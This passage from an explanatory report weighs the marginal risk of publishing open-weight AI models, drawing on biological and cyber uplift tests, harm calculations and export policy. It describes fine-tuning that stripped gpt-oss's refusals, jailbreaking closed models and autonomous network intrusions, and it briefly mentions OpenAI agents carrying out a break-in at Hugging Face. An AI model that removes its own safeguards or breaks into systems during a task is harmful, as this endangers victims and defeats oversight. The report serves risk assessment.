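All the studies so far compared AI with web search, and none tested an open model that somebody was about to publish. The closest thing to a marginal-risk test before a release is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, the open model family it published in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the "High" danger level in the company's safety framework, and whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Only the second question is about marginal risk.

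Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, answered both by doing what a capable attacker might do. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. Then they trained it further on biological problems, with access to a web browser.

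On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%. A developer who tested only the released version would have badly underestimated what an attacker could get from it. However, even the tuned version scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

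Wallace and colleagues then compared the tuned model with what already existed:

- Against o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below the High level, it was one point better on one of OpenAI's four biological tests and worse on the others. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.
- Against DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open model, it was about 3 to 5 points better on average on the SecureBio tests, even when the DeepSeek model could browse the web.
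- Against three open models on OpenAI's own tests, it was generally the most capable, though often by little. Without the extra tuning and the browser, gpt-oss had an equal or near-equal among the open models on most of the tests.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the tuned model did not reach the High level, and the company published the weights. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability beyond what was already available.

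OpenAI tuned gpt-oss for harm but left its open rivals untuned, so comparing them probably overstates what gpt-oss added. However, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get by jailbreaking a closed model. If o3's safeguards stop most attackers in practice, the comparison with o3 understates what gpt-oss added.

The study also had no human participants. It measured what the model could do, which can be a poor predictor of what a novice achieves with it, as the laboratory trial showed.

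OpenAI cut several biology-related training datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. Halving the data apparently protects much less than the thorough filtering in the studies that Z.AI and Concordia AI cite.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI hadn't published the scores at which a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model was to the limit. The limit may have been close, since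 o3 already beat the experts on three of four biological tests, according to METR.

The review was also narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's statement, and OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 working days. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether to publish the weights, or about attackers who build on someone else's work, such as a version of gpt-oss that a biology company had heavily retrained for its own research and then published.

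Wallace and colleagues themselves warned of risk creep across a series of releases, and advised developers to consider absolute risk too.

### Tests of the open models of 2026

The models in these studies are now old. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models should handle dangerous biological questions, reports that Anthropic based its safeguards for Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, on evidence that it could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Open models are only months behind, so similar help may soon be available without the safeguards, if it isn't already.

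Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison, between Beam, the open model it was releasing, and twelve others, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The company set out to show that Beam adds no risk "beyond what is already in the ecosystem", so it used a post-AI baseline. Four of its tests were sets of written questions, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

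| What the questions cover | Human experts (reference score) | Beam | Kimi K3 | Best of the 13 open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33 | 48.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14 | 37.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Practical virology | 21.1 | 52.0 | 50.5 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 31 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 (Beam) |

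DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 38.2% on the research problems and 52% on virology, about the same as Beam. In the last row, Beam scores almost twice the expert reference but only 0.3 points above GLM-5.2, so its score looks alarming compared with the experts and negligible compared with GLM-5.2. Beam did worse than most of the other models on two longer tasks that required software tools as well as knowledge.

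Beam also refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests, while ten of the other models refused 35.9% or fewer. But Reflection AI describes no biological test of a version tuned for harm, so its results are weaker evidence about the worst case than OpenAI's results for gpt-oss.

The company also ran a small trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, using only the model they were given. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open model that served as the baseline. An expert scored each plan against a list of 14 things a workable plan would need.

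The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Most of the difference came from one person with Kimi K3 who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would be about 1.1. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. Reflection AI acknowledged that the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, and concluded only that neither model gives novices material help.

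Even that conclusion goes too far. No group used the internet alone, so the trial can't show how much either model adds to web search. A typical score of zero is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the main concern is the one participant in ten who made progress. With ten people in each group, the trial can't show whether that participant did well because of Kimi K3 or would have done well with any tool.

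Meta reached a similar conclusion after testing a programming model before its open release, judging that the release was unlikely to add to the risk of a biological or chemical catastrophe. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers tests on designing and troubleshooting experiments, including private tests based on high-risk work. Like Reflection AI, Meta was assessing its own product.

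None of these studies gave novices in a laboratory an open model with its refusals removed. The laboratory trial used closed models from 2025, and the scores for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from questions and computer tasks. A trial that separated the two baselines would need three groups, one with the new open model, one with the best older open model and one with only the internet. It would need far more people than the 153 in the largest trial so far, and probably some with training in biology, since novices are not the only possible attackers. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

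## What does the evidence show about uplift for cyberattacks?

Biological experiments have to stop short of a weapon, but testers can study a cyberattack directly by building an imitation company network, letting a model attack it and recording how far it gets. Testers now know much more about what open models can do than Kapoor and colleagues did in early 2024, when their paper judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection.

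That judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't shift the balance sharply towards attackers. Kapoor and colleagues also doubted that keeping models closed would stop many attackers.

### Four to seven months behind

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two contenders for the most capable open model in cyber when they came out. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in skills such as code-breaking and exploiting software flaws. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally take a specialist with ten or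 more years of experience.

AISI estimated how far each open-weight model lagged by finding an older closed model that had scored about as well. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every difficulty level. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network where an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models for hacking. The range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro.

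The gap was six to ten months for the open models of January to September 2025, so it seems to have narrowed. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. It also made no special effort to get the open models to perform their best, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

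Another estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at the top of AISI's range. It is based on GLM-5.3's score on an index from the research group Epoch AI. That index differs from AISI's tests, so the two figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

### Finding a flaw and turning it into an attack

A lag in months doesn't measure how much less an open model can do than a closed one. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. An open model only four months behind could therefore lack everything those jumps added.

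Open models look closest to closed ones at finding vulnerabilities. Axios reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. Its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 on such tasks.

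An attacker also has to exploit the flaw, and closed models keep a large lead at that. CAISI tested this with ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets the faulty software and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. Criminals face a similar task when a company has published a fix that many people haven't installed. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI still rated GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability as similar to that of a closed model from February 2026, which agrees with AISI's figure of four months.

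Kimi K3 came closer a month later. The British and American institutes tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average on ExploitBench.

| Models | ExploitBench score | Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
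| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Leading closed US models | 76.2% | 28.5 |

The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it in 41 tries, while the best closed models managed it about 20 times on average. But Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack without human help in one of ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if somebody directs it at them and gives it access to their network.

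One success in ten is weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A simulation that never penalises noisy failures makes repeated attempts look less risky for the attacker than they are, because on a real network the third failure might alert someone.

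The security company Irregular, which ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, also found that the model struggled to complete long attacks. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the model solved some hard, self-contained problems but none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. It often completed the scouting or an early break-in but failed to complete the remaining steps. The Next Web reported that SaferAI likewise put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks. The cyber comparison with Opus 4.7 is less certain because that model's refusals kept SaferAI from finishing the test.

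Meanwhile, the best closed models have improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI has so far reported results on this network only for OpenAI's models, so the test doesn't show how far behind open-weight models are.

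### The closed model that a criminal can actually use

To make these capability comparisons as favourable as possible to the closed models, CAISI and AISI switched off the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic put around their services. Mythos Preview's 57.2% therefore measures what the model can do without the filters that ordinary customers face.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, below the frontier models, but that is the best score available to a criminal whom the closed services always refuse. A criminal who can jailbreak Opus 4.8 already has a better tool.

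Kapoor and colleagues' doubts about the safeguards on closed models no longer apply to all of them, since some now resist misuse much better than others. In the government tests, the open model Kimi K3 was no more resistant to being used for exploit development than GLM-5.2, another open model.

Price matters too, at least for attackers who would otherwise pay. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts wouldn't help if the model always got stuck at the same step, as a weaker model may well do.

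The tests probably also understate what skilled attackers can get from open models, since CAISI didn't tune GLM-5.2 for hacking. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI made GLM-5.3 better at coding and agentic work solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could start from the same model, although few attackers could match Z.AI's expertise and computing budget. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, but GLM-5.2's weights were already public.

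Defenders still have better access to the strongest tools, which was a condition of the 2024 verdict. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed systems to prepare before comparable abilities become available without safeguards. A window of a few months helps only defenders who get access and fix their systems in time.

### From test scores to money lost

Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried to connect benchmark scores to losses in dollars. Their December 2025 cyber risk models estimate expected harm with and without AI, and break the number of attempts down into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year.

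To estimate the figures with AI, experts considered what attackers could do with a system able to solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report bugs. Each expert gave a best guess and a range. A computer then drew values repeatedly from those ranges to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

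One of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios is a ransomware attack on a small firm. A criminal group breaks in through a flaw in an internet-facing application, steals the firm's data, encrypts its files, and demands money to unlock the files and keep the data private. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so the figures here are invented to show how the calculation works.

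Suppose that without AI a group breaks into a network 10% of the time. Once inside, it has a 50% chance of running its malicious code, a 50% chance of spreading to the important machines and an 80% chance of stealing and encrypting the data. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 2% chance of success. If AI raises the chance of breaking in to 15% and the chance of running the code to 60%, the chance of success rises to 3.6%.

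| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3.6% | 1.8 times |
| Loss per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 times |
| Expected loss each year | $8 million | $32.4 million | 4.05 times |

The marginal risk is $24.4 million a year. None of the four quantities doubles, but the expected loss quadruples because they are multiplied together. In the actual study, the best AI of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It helped most with gaining access, running code and doing the final damage, though the amount of help varied widely.

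The study also tests for "target uplift", in which AI lets the same criminals attack larger or better-defended victims. It pairs the small-firm scenario with one in which an equally capable group attacks a large company. An experiment that only measured how often the group succeeded against small firms would not detect this uplift.

The $24.4 million is the effect of AI as a whole, so it is the wrong number for a decision about open weights. Murray and colleagues assume that all attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting round a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open one, and that they all use it. Suppose the groups already had an older open model that gave them the same advantages as a new one, except for a slightly lower success rate of 3.2%. Expected losses would then be $28.8 million before the new model's release, and the release would add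 $3.6 million.

Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet Murray and colleagues also used them to estimate how much AI helps with phishing. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts behind most of the scenarios tended to give lower estimates of those quantities, so the totals may be too low.

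### Which recorded attacks depended on an open model?

Researchers could in principle check all this against records of real attacks. In their companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues describe using an analysis of more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to find the steps in an attack that normally take a lot of resources but take fewer with AI. But a count of AI-assisted attacks is evidence about open weights only if investigators know which model the attackers used and what they would have done without it.

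The public often doesn't learn which model was used in an AI-assisted attack. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent attacks of this kind on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, without naming the models. These attacks show that AI is now part of real intrusions. Because the models are unknown, the attacks can't be used as evidence against open models or as proof that closed ones are just as bad.

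When investigators do know which model a criminal used, they still have to ask whether a closed one would have worked as well. A fraudster who writes a polite fake invoice with DeepSeek could have got the same text from nearly any chatbot, because nothing in the request looks criminal. Publishing DeepSeek's weights made little difference to that crime, except perhaps to its cost. Open weights matter more when a gang banned by a closed provider continues with an altered copy of GLM-5.2, or when a gang trains a model on data it has stolen and would never send to an American company.

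OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. Open weights contributed nothing to the attack, so an analyst counting AI-related break-ins to judge open models would have to leave it out.

The record also likely undercounts misuse of open models, which is harder to see, as CBS News explains. Even if criminals used open and closed models equally often, the published cases would mostly involve closed ones. Investigators might find an open model on a seized server, but they would have to catch someone first. A short list of confirmed cases involving open models is therefore weak evidence that they are harmless.

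### Why a high score may not mean more harm

Most of the simulated networks have no human defenders. The Last Ones also has no protective software, and it includes a planted route to the target. Zero Energy was more realistic but still had no security staff, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

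The tests can also understate the danger, because they measure a model working alone. AISI noted that a person steering the model might improve the results. A skilled criminal could take over at the step where GLM-5.2 usually gets stuck, then let the model continue. A trial like those in biology, with one group of attackers using an open model and another using only older tools, would measure how much the model helps. The government and company tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had no such human groups.

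Crime statistics won't easily supply the missing evidence. Murray and colleagues suggest checking a risk model against yearly losses: if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, something in the model is wrong. This check works for very large effects, but estimates of the annual cost of cybercrime run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Ordinary year-to-year variation would hide the hypothetical $24.4 million from ransomware, and the $3.6 million from a single release would be even harder to detect.

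## What happens to marginal risk as capable models spread?

The added thefts and ransomware losses calculated so far are yearly figures, so they don't show how many years a release continues to make a difference. That depends on what other developers publish afterwards, because each new open model permanently becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a 1.56-terabyte download, on 27 July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Willison noted that seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. To withdraw K3, Moonshot would have to get those companies, and everyone else with a copy, to delete it.

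In the theft example, older open models had already raised thefts from 20 a year to 45, and a stronger model raises them to 50. If a rival then releases an equally strong model, its marginal risk is zero, although the 30 extra thefts a year continue. Better defences could reduce the total, but withholding the rival's model couldn't.

Marginal risk stays slightly above zero, because equally able models can differ in who can use them. K3's weights take up about a hundred times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop, so most amateurs would have to rent the model from a company that could watch for abuse. A smaller model of equal ability would give the same help to people who want to work unobserved. Such models tend to follow fairly soon. Research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less.

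### How far open models lag behind

The first developer to publish a capability can't point to an equal model that people already have, so it can only argue that somebody else would soon have published one. The usual evidence for that timing is the capability lag. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026.

Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each day of the period, it took the best open model so far and found the last date on which the leading model at that time was not clearly better. It then averaged the gaps between each day and that earlier date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch re-estimated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and it treated an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. This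 rule is generous to open models, and the average gap would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's score to be higher outright.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, illustrates the difference. It scores 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. By score alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind. But Epoch's range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, so it could easily count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model.

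Epoch thinks its method probably understates how far open models lag behind closed ones. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Companies that build closed models also keep some of their best ones to themselves, so the real frontier may be ahead of the models Epoch can score.

The lag varies by task too. Epoch found a lag of about seven months for spatial reasoning, tested on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months for cyber. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. The lag has also varied over time. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before an open model equalled GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 then came out four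 months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, though it didn't fully catch up.

Even a perfect figure for this lag would help with only some decisions. A company considering publishing a leading closed model needs to know how far the best open model trails the best model of any kind, which is what the lag measures. A company whose model would only be the best open one needs to know how soon another open model will match it, and that time can be much shorter than the lag. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and by October Epoch ranked it the top open model for cyber. On that ranking, an open model at least as good as K3 at hacking followed K3 within five weeks.

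### What a head start adds

If an equal open model would have appeared anyway, a release brings the harm forward, and the analyst should count only the harm in between:

harm added in total = harm added per year × years until an equal open model would have appeared

Suppose a new model adds 5 thefts a year over older open models, and a rival would have published an equal one four months later. The release then adds 5 × 4/12, or about 1.7 thefts in all, which is $17,000 in losses at $10,000 per theft. If the first capable model of its kind was as strong as the new one, the same calculation for that model would compare it with web search and start from 30 thefts a year instead of 5.

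| Wait for an equal open model | Total added by a model that improves slightly on older open ones | Total added by the first capable open model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4 thefts | 2.5 thefts |
| 4 months | 1.7 thefts | 10 thefts |
| 1 year | 5 thefts | 30 thefts |
| 2 years | 10 thefts | 60 thefts |
| No equal ever appears | 5 thefts every year | 30 thefts every year |

If the harm is severe enough, the amount an open model adds can be large even when a comparable rival would appear only a few months later. Righetti estimates 12,000 extra expected deaths a year from AI-assisted lone attackers, which would be 4,000 over four months if one open model were the only source of the help. An epidemic that started in those four months could also continue after the rival model appeared.

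The calculation also assumes that an early release has no effect once other models catch up. But other developers can build on published weights, so an early release may bring later ones forward. Suppose publishing now lets rivals release a more capable model two months sooner, and that model adds another 5 thefts a year. The first release is then responsible for a further 0.8 thefts, which raises its total from 1.7 to 2.5. Publishing early also gives defenders less time to prepare.

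### When every developer makes the same forecast

Suppose five developers can each publish an equally strong model, and nobody else will be able to for two years. One of them expects a rival to publish in four months, calculates that its own release would add only 1.7 thefts, and goes ahead. The other four then find an equal model already in circulation, report a marginal risk of zero, and publish too. Their five estimates of marginal risk total 1.7 thefts, but there would have been 10 fewer thefts over the two years if all five had held back.

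The first developer's forecast was accurate, but only because the others reasoned the same way. "Somebody else will publish" is a sound reason to discount the harm when the rival would publish regardless of what the first developer did, but a much weaker one when the rival is waiting to see what others do or would hold back if everyone else did.

One company's caution often has no visible effect on another. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes how, in May 2025, Anthropic flagged a potentially high weapons risk in its closed model Opus 4 while DeepSeek updated its open model R1 with minimal constraints. The centre calls R1 the more capable model on aggregate benchmarks, though Epoch's table puts it slightly behind, at 142.2 to Opus 4's 143.4. Neither comparison shows that R1 was as useful for making a weapon, because Anthropic hadn't disclosed the tests behind its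 judgement. A forecast about an "equal" model needs to concern the dangerous ability, which general scores measure only loosely.

Marginal risk also depends on who is assessing it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that supporters of open models think bad people will get them regardless. A small company can say this with some justification, since it controls only one release among many. A government whose rules cover several leading developers can influence more of the releases, so it can't treat all of those developers' releases as given. Two governments that could agree on a common rule would have even less reason to treat them that way.

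### Kimi K3 as a test

The "somebody else will" argument would have been strong in the summer of 2026. Suppose an American company had held a model equal to K3 at the start of July and had published its weights because a Chinese equivalent was imminent. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, and The Wire China (2026) reports that within a day it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard. Moonshot released the weights eleven days after the launch. The American release would have brought the capability forward by less than a month, adding about 0.4 thefts in the invented example.

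Moonshot also had reasons to publish K3's weights that didn't depend on American open models. Three days after presenting K3, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies serve customers Moonshot couldn't. K3's licence requires larger hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, so the company may earn something from their use.

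Moonshot may have relied partly on Anthropic's models to build K3. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim in February 2026 that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from Claude. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) reports that in July the US government accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to develop K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the count of exchanges doesn't show how much K3 gained from them. But if distillation explains much of K3's strength, open models would take longer to match closed ones if closed developers got better at catching it, and forecasts based on past lags would then be too short.

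### Will China keep its models open?

Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so any forecast of what would happen anyway depends partly on what Beijing decides. Observers have speculated that China would close its models ever since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the releases continued. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July 2026 about limiting overseas access. Days later, President Xi Jinping gave a speech calling for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that China wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

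On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would require licences to export the most advanced models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, any of which would bring a model under the rule:

- training that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached
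- a size of at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten on any of several measures, including performance and usage

K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit in China's draft export rule, but the draft exempts technology that is already public. Beijing can therefore slow the rise in the baseline of publicly available capability, but not lower it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government plans streamlined procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences. If officials approve these exports routinely, the rule may change little. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models but is not doing so now. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export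 Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal.

Even a modest chance of closure can raise the estimate of added harm considerably. Suppose a developer had expected an equal open model in four months, but now sees a 30% chance that Beijing will block such releases. If that happens, it expects to wait two years for one from elsewhere. The average wait is then 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 24, or 10 months, and the developer's release adds about 4.2 thefts instead of 1.7. Four months is still the most likely wait, but using only that figure would understate the added harm by more than half.

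ChinaTalk notes that the draft gives companies a reason to rush out large models before it becomes final, which would shorten the wait now and perhaps lengthen it later. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of the three-trillion-parameter model in early November. It is unclear from one release whether Moonshot was hurrying or expected no trouble.

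K3.1 Pro is also a weaker substitute for K3 in hacking than its general ability suggests, because Moonshot removed cyber-related material from its training. In the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the changes, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). No one independent has confirmed this modest drop. But other companies took similar steps that autumn. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before release, and Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

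At the end of 2026, a developer with a strong general model could still reasonably expect a Chinese model to match it within months. That forecast had become much harder to defend for models unusually good at breaking into computers, and a developer who relied on it for such a model would probably underestimate how much risk its release adds.

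## How much do defences and adaptation lower marginal risk?

A more capable open model adds harm only if the attacks people make with it succeed, which depends partly on defenders. Banks add checks and software companies fix flaws, sometimes using the same model as the attackers. This is why Kapoor and colleagues made ease of defence a step in their framework.

In the theft example, older open models allow 45 thefts a year and a new one raises that to 50. How much a defence reduces the 5 added thefts depends on whether defenders would have built it without the release.

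| Defenders' response | Thefts a year without the release | Thefts a year with it | Thefts the release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Banks add checks they had planned anyway, which stop half of all thefts | 22.5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Banks use the new model to build checks they couldn't build before, which stop a fifth of all thefts | 45 | 40 | −5 |
| Only one bank in ten installs the checks built with the new model | 45 | 49 | 4 |

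Checks that banks had planned anyway reduce the added harm, but they can't make it negative, because they would also prevent thefts without the release. The release makes people safer only if enough defenders use the new model to do something they couldn't have done with an older or closed one. In the last row, even the one prevented theft could still happen at another bank if thieves learn which banks have the checks.

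### Where defenders can step in

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities developers create or how those capabilities spread. It divides the measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. If criminals use AI to write phishing emails that steal a company's secrets, the company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and letting very few of them open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep false documents on its servers, which limit the damage after a theft by misleading whoever buys the stolen files.

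Each of these measures lowers one factor in the formula for expected harm. Avoidance lowers the number of attempts, defence the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy the loss per success. Suppose each measure cuts its factor by 20%. With the new model, thieves then make 800 attempts, 4% succeed and each success costs the victim $8,000, so the expected loss is $256,000 a year instead of $500,000. The loss that the release adds falls from $50,000 to $25,600.

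Bernardi and colleagues argue that controls on the models themselves will become less effective as training gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. But adaptation can be slow. Society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely known, and with AI, organisations may lack the money, staff or international agreements to respond in time.

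### The adaptation buffer

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability first appearing in leading models and spreading widely. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier, but she opposes trying to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading indefinitely. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government that tried to stop a given level from spreading would have to police smaller and smaller developers, and would still fail. She supports delaying the spread for a while, because delay gives defenders a longer buffer in which to prepare. Better forecasting also lengthens the buffer, since defenders can start before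 the capability arrives. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

NTIA's "policymaking runway" covers much the same period, but NTIA wanted officials to use it to decide whether to restrict open models, while Toner wants governments and companies to use it to work on defence.

Defenders can't use the whole buffer. Suppose an open model will match the best closed one in six months. If defenders wait two months for access to the closed model and need five more to find the flaws in their systems and install fixes, attackers will have an equally good model for a month while the systems are still vulnerable. Toner also warns that somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

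### What defenders did after Claude Mythos Preview

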